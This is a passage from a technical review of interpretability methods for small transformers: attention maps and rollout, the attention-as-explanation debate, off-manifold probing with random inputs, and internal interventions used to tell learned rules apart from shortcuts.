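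The network does cope with them, which makes "shortcut" an awkward name for what it has learned. The word fits in the broad sense, because the network relies on old values where a few recent ones would do. But the method uses a repetition in the low bits that follows from the generating rule, not from an accident of the training set. For any odd multiplier, the lowest $k$ bits recur after $2^k$ steps, even when the full sequence has a shorter period than $m$. The method is limited by how much of the sequence it needs and by its dependence on the modulus. Copying binary digits doesn't help when the modulus is 2,187, a power of 3.

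### Learning to copy before learning to generalise

Tao and colleagues also trained networks on sequences with many different moduli and tested them on moduli left out of training. This task required at least three layers. Some training sequences were longer than their periods, so a network could predict the later parts by copying entire numbers from one period earlier. A six-layer network learned these sequences early in training. Much later, its accuracy rose on sequences with longer periods and, at the same time, on unseen moduli.

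Copying whole cycles is a shortcut in the stricter sense, because it does not generalise to new moduli. Tao and colleagues found that networks trained only on short-period sequences failed to generalise, while those trained only on long-period sequences did so without the long delay between learning the training data and succeeding on new moduli.

The general solution still shows a ladder for the lower digits. To use this solution, the network has to determine which digits are relevant. In a four-layer network, Tao and colleagues found a head that attends to the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. When they took this head's output from a run with modulus 1,024 and inserted it into a run with modulus 2,048, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. No other head had this effect.

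Other heads group numbers by their remainders for particular prime factors. When the modulus was 2,352, or $2^4 \cdot 3 \cdot 7^2$, disabling the head that groups numbers modulo 14 left the network unable to predict the base-7 digits, while accuracy on the base-2 and base-3 digits stayed above chance. A head in a later layer attends to earlier positions at distances that are multiples of 4 when the modulus is 2,048 and multiples of 14 when it is 2,352. The distances at which this network copies therefore change with the sequence.

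### Larger and scrambled generators

Tao and colleagues extended the fixed-modulus task to $m = 2^{32}$, using two layers and splitting each number into base-256 digits. The number of items a network needs for perfect accuracy grows slowly, roughly as the fourth root of $m$, whereas the three-value formula would need no more items for a large modulus than for a small one. The number of items needed also varies between networks that differ only in their random starting weights or in the random choice of training data. At $m = 2^{32}$, one of five networks reached and kept perfect accuracy.

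Permuted congruential generators should be harder to predict in this way, because their scrambling removes the short cycles from the output bits. Tao and Barkeshli trained four-layer transformers on several variants with a 16-bit hidden state and an 8-bit output. Networks trained on a single variant were almost perfect after 128 outputs, and one network trained on all the variants exceeded 90% accuracy on each after 512 outputs. Even when the output was only the top bit of an unscrambled generator, a network predicted the 256th output with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

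The steps at powers of two persist. In the first layer, attention is strongest at distances of 64, 128 and 256, while later layers attend to nearer items. Tao and Barkeshli take this as a sign that some regularity in the bits remains after the scrambling, but they have not identified it and leave a full account of the network's method to future work.

For one widely used variant, the networks needed about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$ outputs to reach 90% accuracy, or 128 outputs for $m = 2^{16}$ and 1,024 for $m = 2^{22}$. Tao and Barkeshli calculate that about five outputs contain enough information to identify the multiplier, the increment and the starting state. This comparison counts less against the networks than the one with the three-value formula, because a network might have no feasible way to use so few outputs. Five are enough for someone who can try every combination, but the number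 of combinations grows as $m^{2.5}$.

The number of outputs a network needs to reach a given accuracy also depends on its size. Tao and Barkeshli report that larger models reach by the 128th output the accuracy that smaller ones reach by the 256th. The position of a step in accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the sequence. A network may be able to use a regularity in principle but fail to do so until it has seen it several times.

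Average accuracy over training data is much less informative than any of these curves. Li and Zeng trained a 12-layer model on outputs of the Mersenne Twister, a more complicated generator, and reached near-perfect training accuracy. The training sets had 256 to 4,096 items, so the model could have memorised them, and the average doesn't show which earlier outputs it used.

### Where the curves stop being informative

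Accuracy can rise with position for reasons unrelated to old values. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a model whose accuracy at predicting the next bracket climbs from 25% to 77% near the end of the sequence, because the sequences become more predictable as they approach their end. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could identify the bracket due to close next almost perfectly throughout, and its accuracy fell slightly at the end. A change in accuracy therefore points to a shortcut only if the task is equally solvable at every position. Order-3 recurrences with a single known rule meet this condition, and so do congruential generators with a known modulus from the fourth item on.

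The more basic limit is that accuracy cannot distinguish the two solutions at positions where both are available. A network that is right from the first prediction onwards must predict the early items without the shortcut. It might use the same method for the rest of the sequence or switch to the shortcut as soon as it can, and its accuracy would be the same. Chen and colleagues found such a switch in a network trained on a rule whose shortcut has delay 1. Their tests with altered inputs indicate that the network follows the original rule at the earliest positions and the shortcut afterwards.

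## What attention maps show and what they miss

Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information between positions, so attention weights are an obvious place to look for the positions a network reads. They are also easy to obtain, because the network computes them for every prediction. Researchers usually plot them as a grid called an attention map, with one row for each position and one column for each position it can attend to. Using these maps as evidence of the network's method requires some care.

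### Measuring one head

The simplest measurement is the total weight a head places on the determining positions. In the first section's example, the scores 0, 0, 3 and 3 put 95% of the attention on the last two digits, the determining positions for the mod-2 rule. A head that copied from three steps back would put its weight on lag 3 and none on lags 1 and 2.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, whatever the positions:

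$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log_2 \alpha_{ij}$$

The weights in the example have an entropy of 1.28 bits. Raising 2 to this power gives 2.4, which we can read as the effective number of positions. Four equal weights give 2 bits, or four positions. The head that copies has an entropy of 0, so low entropy is not evidence of the intended solution.

Both measures also depend on sequence length, so a head can look less focused on a longer sequence even if it scores positions the same way. If the two determining positions always score 3 and all others score 0, they receive 95% of the attention among 4 positions, 74% among 16 and 39% among 64. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* describes the same build-up of weight on uninformative tokens.

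### Following attention through the layers

In a network with several layers, information can also reach a position by way of another one. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such indirect routes. They average the attention weights of all heads in layer $\ell$ into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, mix it with the identity matrix $I$, and multiply the results across the $L$ layers:

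$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. To get the entry $R_{ij}$, we multiply the weights along each path from item $j$ to position $i$ and add up the products over all paths.

Suppose in the first layer position 2 attends only to position 1 and position 3 only to itself, and in the second layer position 3 attends only to position 2. The second layer's map then shows no weight from position 3 on item 1. Rollout gives position 3 shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for the three items, so it captures the indirect route from item 1 through position 2. But it gives items 1 and 2 equal shares, even though position 2 may have only passed on information from item 1.

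Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between these changes and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. The correlation with rollout rose with depth, to 0.71 in the last layer. But on a sentiment classifier, rollout did little better than raw attention, and neither correlated above 0.13 with the sensitivity of the output to each word.

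Abnar and Zuidema's verb network could attend in both directions. They warn that in a model that predicts from left to right, rollout favours the earliest tokens. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every head spreads its attention equally over the positions available to it, two layers of rollout from the third position give the first, second and third positions shares of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After 16 layers, the depth of Llama-3.2-1B, the first position's share is 0.98, although no head gave it more weight than the other available positions.

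In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) study transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. The rows of the rollout matrix become more alike with depth, but multiplying attention matrices can produce this convergence, so it is not in itself evidence of learning. They note that rollout omits the value vectors, normalisation steps and feedforward networks, and they use it as a diagnostic of attention, not as a causal explanation.

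### Attention compared with a reference mask

*Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik et al., 2025) used attention rollout to check whether language models attend to the tokens a task requires. For each task, a solver program writes out the answer step by step and records in a reference mask which past tokens each output token depends on. If the task is to reverse "dh13", the mask for the first output character marks only the "3".

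The first version of the paper, from February 2025, has six tasks, including string reversal, long addition and long multiplication. In value assignment, the model translates a string using a table in the input, and in the successor task it continues a series of numbers. In the flip-flop task, the model reads a list of commands that write, flip or ignore bits in memory registers, then reports the current value of one register. Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model, on these tasks and also trained models from random weights.

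A revised version from July 2025 has five main tasks and adds two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The table gives its results for Llama. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

| Task | In-distribution inputs | Out-of-distribution inputs | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy out of distribution | Single tokens right, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
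| String reversal | 1–10 characters | 11–50 characters | 95.8% | 53.8% | 96.2% |
| Long addition | 1–4 digits | 5–10 digits | 96.9% | 1.6% | 64.8% |
| Long multiplication | 1–3 digits | 4–6 digits | 86.0% | 0% | 73.9% |
| Flip-flop | 10 commands | 11–100 commands | 100% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Value assignment | 5 table entries, 5 symbols | 10–50 entries, 10–20 symbols | 94.0% | 0.5% | 65.3% |

The models trained from random weights scored near zero out of distribution. This result is hard to interpret because most of them had not learned the tasks. Their accuracy in distribution was 5% on string reversal and 69% on the flip-flop task, and reached 100% only on the successor task.

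To compare attention with the masks, Spiegel and colleagues compute an attention score, the average share of an output token's rollout that falls on its reference tokens. In the first version, the fine-tuned model's score on string reversal fell from 0.084 in distribution to 0.045 out of distribution, and accuracy fell too. In the revised version, they report scores on the longer strings of 4.6% for correct predictions and 2.4% for incorrect ones. Qwen and Gemma show the same pattern on this task.

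Longer strings probably explain part of both differences. They leave a smaller share of attention for each token, and they may also contain most of the errors. If errors were spread evenly over strings of 11 to 50 characters, a token accuracy of 96% would leave only about a third of the strings fully correct, instead of 54%. The errors must therefore cluster in some strings, most likely the longest. Comparing right and wrong predictions at the same length would show how much of each difference remains.

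The scores are also hard to compare between models. On value assignment, Gemma's score is 5.0% for correct tokens and 4.9% for incorrect ones. Both are higher than Llama's 3.3% for correct tokens, yet Gemma gets only 19% of the tokens right, while Llama gets 65%. The low scores for correct predictions are less surprising because much of a deep model's rollout can end up on the first tokens.

In the flip-flop task, the relationship is reversed. In the first version, incorrect predictions scored 0.38 and correct ones 0.19, so the model attended more to the needed tokens when it was wrong. This may be because a register with many flips has more reference tokens, which raises the total and makes the value harder to compute. The revised version reports the comparison only for string reversal and value assignment.

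A model can attend to the right tokens and still use them incorrectly. *Mind's Eye (2026)*, a benchmark of visual puzzles for models that process images and text, reports that models remained well below human accuracy even on the quarter of items where they attended most to the correct option.

### Redirecting the attention

Spiegel and colleagues also looked at single heads that find the right character in string reversal. On longer strings, the attention of such a head stayed sharp but moved to a distant, irrelevant token, so measuring its entropy would not have revealed the problem. They suspect that the model's encoding of position fails at distances that did not occur in training.

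They then picked the heads that attended most to the reference tokens on in-distribution inputs and, on longer inputs, added a constant to those heads' weights on the reference tokens. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the scores because they changed the attention and observed the result. It shows that the rest of the network can often produce the right answer once the right token reaches it.

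The solver's mask supplied the token's location, so this result does not show that the network could find the token by itself. Spiegel and colleagues also tuned the number of heads and the size of the constant to get the largest improvement. In value assignment, adding the constant everywhere did not work, so they strengthened only weights that already exceeded a threshold.

A model whose attention doesn't match the mask can still compute the answer reliably. It could spread attention over irrelevant tokens that hardly change the output. The feedforward layers, which rollout ignores, might also remove the influence of a token that received attention.

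### The dispute over attention as explanation

These caveats are part of an argument that began with recurrent networks, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

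Neither held consistently. When they removed words one at a time, the changes in the output correlated only weakly with the attention weights, with averages between 0.08 and 0.49 depending on the dataset. They then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words such as "diabetic" almost determine the answer and moving attention away from them did change the output.

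Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a network that would produce those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly need attention. Alternative weights prove little on such tasks. On one set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

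They then trained complete networks to match the original predictions using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights differed less from the originals than those in Jain and Wallace's search. They also used the weights to guide a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter.

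Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether an explanation must be plausible (convincing to people) or faithful to the network's actual computation. A second explanation can exist without making the first one false. Only faithfulness matters for determining which solution a network uses, and there Jain and Wallace's point largely holds. An attention map is weak evidence for a computation if a very different map would have produced the same output.

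### Balanced brackets without a pointer to the match

Wiegreffe and Pinter had to train their networks specifically to attend elsewhere, but Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that ordinary training can produce very different attention maps for the same task. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component of a network at a time.

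Wen and colleagues use the task of predicting brackets in sequences such as "[()]", where every bracket must close in the right order. The type of the next closing bracket depends on the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. A parser would keep the unmatched brackets on a stack and look at the top one, so it is natural to expect a head to attend to that bracket. Wen and colleagues call this a stack-like pattern.

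They prove that a two-layer transformer doesn't need it. They assume that the first layer gives each bracket $x$ a vector $h(x)$ that encodes only its type and its depth of nesting. Let $o$ and $c$ be an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, let $q$ and $q'$ be any two closing brackets from which the second layer might make a prediction while other brackets are still open, and let $W_K$ and $W_Q$ be the matrices that produce keys and queries. The balance condition is

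$$\big(h(o) - h(c)\big)^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q \,\big(h(q) - h(q')\big) = 0$$

The difference between the scores of an opening bracket $o$ and its partner $c$ is the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. If this difference is $a$, the opening bracket always receives $e^a$ times the weight of its partner. The network can then give the partner a value vector that points in the opposite direction and is $e^a$ times as long, so the two contributions cancel and only unmatched brackets contribute to the sum.

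Under mild conditions, a network that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy this equation. Inserting the same matched pair of brackets repeatedly doesn't change the correct prediction. If each copy left a small remainder, the remainders would eventually outweigh everything else, and the output would no longer depend on the last unmatched bracket.

Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all scores are equal, so every difference is zero. In the prefix "([]", the values of "[" and "]" cancel, which leaves the value of "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". Adding a hundred more "[]" pairs shrinks the average without changing its direction, and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length, removes the difference in size. If several brackets are still open, their values point in different directions depending on their type and depth, and the feedforward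 network can select the deepest one.

The network also needs a start token. A head with uniform attention computes only the proportion of each token in the prefix, so without a start token it can't distinguish "(" from "((", which both consist entirely of opening brackets. With one, the prefix length can be computed from the start token's share.

The proof that balance can be enough uses a slightly unusual architecture that normalises the attention output before adding the residual connection. In the standard GPT design, the attention output would shrink towards zero on long sequences with many completed pairs, so this construction would not work at every length. The argument that a perfect solution has to be balanced still applies to the standard design.

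A diffuse attention map can belong to a fully general solution. Uniform attention here still works on longer inputs, so it is not a shortcut in that sense. It also reads no more than the task requires, because finding the last unmatched bracket takes information about the brackets after it.

### What trained bracket networks do

A proof that such solutions exist does not show whether training finds them. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. Most of the second-layer attention maps did not point to the matching bracket, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights often had quite different maps. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform, networks still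 reached more than 99% accuracy.

The variation between two networks is the sum of the squared differences between their attention maps of the same sequence. Over 40 random starts, it averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights. Restricting the first layer to encoding type and depth reduced the average to 0.24, but most of the maps were still not stack-like.

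A network may use the matching bracket's type even when its second-layer map does not point at that bracket, because the first layer may already have moved the type to another position. Still, anyone who expected a stack-like map would have wrongly concluded that these networks could not do the task.

The networks were accurate on short sequences but less accurate on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, so they had not learned a fully general method. Those that violated the balance condition most tended to do worst. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for any difference between a network's output on a sequence and its output on the same sequence preceded by some completed pairs. Networks trained with this penalty had better balanced attention and were more accurate on long sequences.

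The improvement doesn't prove that balance was the cause, since the penalty directly trains the network to ignore completed pairs. In a second experiment, where sequences could stop before all brackets had closed, balance no longer predicted accuracy on long sequences, but the penalty still helped.

Neat attention maps can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to output its bracket sequence unchanged, and it reached over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads attended almost only to closing brackets. This pattern has nothing to do with copying the current item, which the residual connection can carry through the network without any attention.

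### What a map can rule out

The inference is safer when the needed tokens receive no attention at all. Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so an item cannot affect a prediction if no chain of attention weights, through any head in any layer, connects it to the position that makes the prediction. Rollout is then zero for the item, and the parts of the network that rollout ignores cannot give it any influence. In the mod-2 task, for example, a network with no such chain from lag 1 cannot be adding the last two digits.

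Spiegel and colleagues similarly conclude that a model that attends to none of the relevant tokens has not learned the task's correct algorithm. This holds for reversing random strings, where a character can't be inferred from the others. In the mod-2 task, a lack of attention to lags 1 and 2 rules out only the intended solution, because a model can copy from lag 3 instead.

Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so researchers have to decide how small a weight counts as zero. A small weight can matter if the value vector is large, or if many small weights add up. In the congruential generators of the previous section, the head needed its many small weights to predict the higher bits. Researchers also have to check every layer and head, because averaging over heads or plotting only the last layer can hide a path from an input position to the output.

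When a map shows attention on a position, that position is a candidate for further tests. The attention peaks at powers of two in the congruential generators became convincing because accuracy jumped at the same distances. For the mod-2 task, a head with nearly all its weight on lag 3 suggests copying. An invalid sequence such as 1, 0, 0 can test this.

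## Altered inputs on which the solutions disagree

Suppose the last four values of a sequence are 5, 1, 0, 7. A network that predicts the next value by adding the last three outputs 8, while one that uses the shortcut $2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$ outputs 14 − 5 = 9. These four values break the rule, which requires a 6 after 5, 1, 0. If the last value were 6, both formulas would give 7.

Subtracting the rule from the shortcut shows when they disagree:

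$$(2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}) - (q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}) = q_{t-1} - (q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} + q_{t-4})$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the latest value breaks the rule, so it is zero on every valid sequence. If we draw the four values independently at random modulo 127, it is zero with probability 1/127, so the two formulas give different answers on almost every random input.

The same logic applies to tasks without arithmetic. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains models to judge whether parentheses are balanced, on a million sequences that either nest properly or contain unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model can get all of these right by checking the nesting or by counting. The test sequences, such as "))((", have equal numbers of each in the wrong order, so a model that accepts them is counting. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same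 task and reports that independently trained models cluster around these two rules.

In that task the researchers knew both candidates in advance. A recurrence has many equivalent formulas, so it helps to have a method that finds the formula instead of choosing between two.

### Recovering a formula from random sequences

Chen and colleagues call their method off-manifold probing because its inputs lie outside the set (or manifold) of valid sequences. They first use attention maps to find candidate lags, which are the distances from each prediction to all positions that receive substantial attention in any head or layer. They group neighbouring predictions with similar patterns. For order-3 rules they add lags 1, 2 and 3, so that the fit can return the rule even if it is not evident from the maps.

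They then feed the network sequences in which every value is an independent random draw from 0 to 126. If $\hat{q}_t$ is the network's prediction and $D$ is the set of candidate lags, they look for coefficients $\beta_d$ such that

$$\hat{q}_t = \sum_{d \in D} \beta_d\, q_{t-d} \pmod{127}$$

Each random sequence gives one equation. For a small example, take only lags 1 and 4 as candidates. Suppose the network outputs 9 when these lags hold 7 and 5, and outputs 2 when they hold 3 and 4:

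$$7\beta_1 + 5\beta_4 = 9, \qquad 3\beta_1 + 4\beta_4 = 2$$

Multiplying the first equation by 3 and the second by 7 makes the $\beta_1$ terms equal. Subtracting then leaves $13\beta_4 = -13$, so $\beta_4 = -1$ and $\beta_1 = 2$, which is the shortcut. This procedure, Gaussian elimination, removes one unknown at a time. It works the same way modulo 127 as with ordinary numbers, except that dividing means multiplying by an inverse.

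Gaussian elimination works only if one formula fits every equation, so a single stray output can make it fail. When that happens, Chen and colleagues use RANSAC (random sample consensus), which solves a few randomly chosen equations, counts how many of the others the solution fits, and repeats this many times to find the formula that fits the most. If a network follows a formula with six candidate lags on 90% of the inputs, a random set of six equations contains no stray output about half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

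The last step is to compute the agreement, the share of random sequences on which the network and the formula give the same output. An unrelated formula would agree less than 1% of the time.

### Formulas that change with position

Chen and colleagues applied the method to four order-3 networks, chosen as representative cases. They found that two of them switched from the rule to a shortcut, as mentioned earlier. The network with a delay-9 shortcut switched much later in the sequence than the one with a delay-1 shortcut. The network with a delay-13 shortcut followed the rule at every position they tested. The fourth network, which also had a delay-1 shortcut, never switched, because its training put extra weight on the first prediction.

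Any three values can start a valid sequence, so random inputs add nothing to an ordinary accuracy test at the first prediction. Random inputs become useful from the fifth item on. The network with delay 9 makes eight more predictions before its shortcut becomes available, and valid sequences alone could not show whether it uses the rule for them or some other equivalent formula.

### Formulas for missing values

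Chen and colleagues also trained networks on the rule that adds the last two values, with a blank token in place of some of the values. When lags 1 and 2 are blank but lags 3 and 4 are visible, a network can't add the last two values. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a formula that still works:

$$q_t = 3q_{t-3} + 2q_{t-4}$$

When only lags 2 and 5 are visible among the last six, the coefficients are less obvious:

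$$q_t = 66q_{t-2} + 64q_{t-5} \pmod{127}$$

After 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, for example, this gives 66·3 + 64·1 = 262, which is 8 modulo 127.

For the probes, Chen and colleagues kept the blanks in place and randomised the visible values. For all three patterns of blanks they report, including the two above, the recovered formula used different lags and coefficients from the original rule, and agreement ranged from 90.0% to 98.8%.

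They conclude that the networks can predict the target directly, without reconstructing the missing values. The formulas alone don't show this, because a network could compute lag 2 from lags 3 and 4, then compute lag 1, and add the two. Its output would still be $3q_{t-3} + 2q_{t-4}$ on every random input. Off-manifold probing shows how the output depends on the input values, but not the intermediate steps the network uses to compute it.

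### High and low agreement

High agreement is unlikely to occur by chance. The fit can return any coefficients, and for an order-3 rule only about one set in two million would also predict valid sequences correctly. If the fit returns the rule or an equivalent formula, and agreement is high across far more inputs than there are coefficients, the network has almost certainly learned to compute that formula on random inputs.

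Agreement may be low because the list of candidates lacks a lag that the network uses. If a network uses the shortcut $2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$ but lag 4 is not a candidate, the $q_{t-4}$ term looks like noise, and agreement falls below 1% even though the network does simple arithmetic. The network might also compute something nonlinear, or use different formulas on different inputs.

The random values may also disrupt a computation that works well on valid sequences. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a similar ambiguity in tests that remove parts of an input. If the model is not retrained, accuracy could drop because information was lost or because the removal created an unnatural input.

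### A random beginning and a valid end

In a second design, Chen and colleagues randomized only the early part of the sequence. They trained networks on two order-2 rules without labels. One rule adds the last two values, and the other adds twice the last value to three times the one before it. For each test, they drew six random values and applied one of the rules twice to get items 7 and 8. The network then had to predict item 9.

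Items 5 to 8 follow a single rule, and for order-2 rules, four consecutive values always determine the next one. A network that relies on earlier items, for example by copying from one period back, should fail. Each of five one- or two-layer networks received 200 random beginnings per rule and reached at least 98% accuracy on both rules.

Chen and colleagues then gave item 5 each of its 127 possible values and kept the other items fixed. Accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 99.6%, and only one network fell below 95%. The last three values are therefore nearly enough for these networks, although item 5 still has some influence. In principle, too, three values are usually enough to tell the two rules apart, because the rules give the same item 8 for only one in 127 pairs of items 6 and 7.

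In this setting, the networks mostly predicted correctly whatever value item 5 in the test held, even though one head attends to that item's position, lag 4. A reader relying on attention maps would have inferred a larger role for the older values, so Chen and colleagues base their conclusion on the altered inputs.

The test shows that the networks can work from recent values, but it does not identify the formula they use. For example, for the rule that adds two values, the formula $2q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}$ gives the same item 9 as the rule, using items 7 and 6.

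A third test can distinguish these formulas. When a tag before each value identifies the rule, the network doesn't have to infer it, so all the values can be random. Chen and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with the result of applying the tagged rule to the last two values. In four training runs without blanks, 100% of the predictions matched.

In four other runs, the training sequences had 10% blanks and the test sequences had none. Two of these networks again agreed completely. The other two agreed on 64% and 80% of predictions, and all their failures involved the rule that adds the last two values, where they agreed on only 29% and 59%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of these networks use information from further back, which is plausible because they had to learn to predict without one of the last two values. The test does not show what they compute instead, and four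 runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Replacing one input at a time

A simpler test measures how much the output depends on each input without fitting a formula. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on groups of five numbers $a, b, c, d, u$ between 0 and 63. The first four satisfy

$$(a \;\text{op}_1\; b) \;\text{op}_2\; c = d$$

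where each operation is one of seven that act on binary digits, such as AND, OR and XOR (which gives 1 where two digits differ). The network has to identify both operations and then apply the second one to the result of the first and the new number $u$.

Gray replaced one number at a time with a random value in four models, each trained with a different pair of operations withheld. Replacing $a$ or $b$ changed the model's answer for the first operation in 62–74% of cases, and replacing $c$ or $d$ changed its answer for the second in 69–79%. Replacing $u$, which contains no information about either operation, changed the answers in at most 3% of cases.

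These percentages show that the answers depend on the inputs, but not that the network uses the inputs correctly. After a random change to $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$, there may be no pair of operations that fits, in which case there is no right answer to compare with. The test with $u$ can't show how much of the effect comes from such impossible inputs, because every value of $u$ is possible.

Gray's second test avoids this problem by choosing replacements that fit a different operation. For example, the numbers 9, 3, 6, 14 fit XOR followed by OR, because 9 XOR 3 is 10 and 10 OR 6 is 14. If we replace 6 and 14 with 15 and 10, the sequence fits XOR followed by AND, because 10 AND 15 is 10. A network that uses the numbers correctly should change its second answer and keep its first.

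Gray started from 200 examples of XOR followed by OR and made such replacements for each of the seven operations. The network identified the new operation in 77–100% of cases. When the replacements were for $a$ and $b$, it kept the correct second operation in 94–100% of cases. These results are better evidence than those from random replacements, because every altered input has a right answer and the network usually gives it.

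### Whether unnatural inputs reveal the usual computation

Random sequences are unlike anything in the training data, so a network might process them differently from valid ones. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) raises this objection to tests that remove words from a text. In its example, a model learns the sentiment of single words and then receives a mask token in place of a word. The token never appeared in training, so the model's response depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, not on what it learned from the data.

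Hase and colleagues accept that the altered input causes the change in a trained model's output, but they are concerned that this change may not reflect what the model learned. As a remedy, they also train models on texts with most of the words removed, which lowers test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

This remedy would not work for recurrences, because a sequence that breaks the rule has no correct next value, whereas the shortened texts keep their original label. Any target researchers chose for such a sequence would favour some formulas over others, and so influence what they want to measure.

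Arbitrary responses to strange inputs can't explain high agreement, because such responses would not follow an exact formula that also works on valid sequences. But the network could still use a different formula on valid sequences. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how this kind of mismatch can arise when researchers change a network's internal values. An unnatural state can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

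Their example is a small circuit that adds the outputs of three units and chooses class A if the total is positive. The third unit outputs zero for all natural inputs. To turn a class B input into class A, they add the average difference between the classes to the input's internal values. In one case, only the third unit is then active, so the circuit chooses class A as expected, but through a unit it never uses on natural inputs.

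We can construct a similar case for the rule that adds three values. Let $e_t = q_{t-1} - q_{t-2} - q_{t-3} - q_{t-4}$, which is zero on every valid sequence. Suppose a network computes the shortcut and subtracts $e_t$:

$$(2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}) - e_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}$$

This network agrees with the rule on every random input, but on valid sequences $e_t$ is zero, so the shortcut alone gives the answer. Such a network is possible but unlikely, because subtracting zero never improves a prediction in training.

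Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models to test detection methods, and also searched for them in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the interventions that produced the expected answer depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on a task about singular and plural verbs, but that intervention deliberately avoided the direction that normally carries the answer. These figures are only a rough guide to how often hidden pathways matter in practice, because the interventions changed internal values instead of inputs, and the check can miss pathways whose units all stay within their natural ranges.

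The test with a random beginning reduces the worry because the most recent values still obey the rule, so a pathway that responds to violations among them, like the one that computes $e_t$, stays inactive. The unnatural early values should not matter if the network predicts from recent ones. If it normally relies on the early values, it could pass the test only by having a second method that works without them.

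Correct answers after a random beginning show that the recent values are enough for the network, but not that it ignores the early values on valid sequences. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies the ability of transformers to preserve the intended computation when part of the input is corrupted, including small transformers trained only on clean arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. A network with this ability might use the early values when they are valid and work without them when they are not. Researchers can test whether a network uses the early values by keeping the sequence valid and blocking access to the early positions.

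## Interventions inside the network

In the mod-2 task, a network that adds the last two digits and one that copies the digit from three steps back give the same answers on every valid sequence. Researchers can tell them apart without breaking the sequence's rule by changing the network's computation while it runs. For example, blocking access to the digit three steps back should make the copying network less accurate but not affect the adding network.

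### Blocking, removing and copying

Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another. It sets the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weight becomes zero and the other weights grow to add up to 1. In the first section's example, a head with scores 0, 0, 3 and 3 for the digits 1, 1, 0, 1 output 0.52, which led to the prediction 1. Blocking the last digit changes the remaining weights to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the output falls to 0.09. The feedforward network would then predict 0, as it would if the last two digits were both 0.

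A knockout blocks only the direct read, so information about the digit may still reach the answer position through another position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which used knockouts, lists this leakage as a limitation. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same leakage in models that process images and text. The question's content reached the answer position through the punctuation and other tokens in between, even when the answer position could not attend to the question.

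Subspace ablation removes one kind of information from a vector. A probe first finds the directions in which the network's vectors vary with some property. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, the intervention replaces the vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

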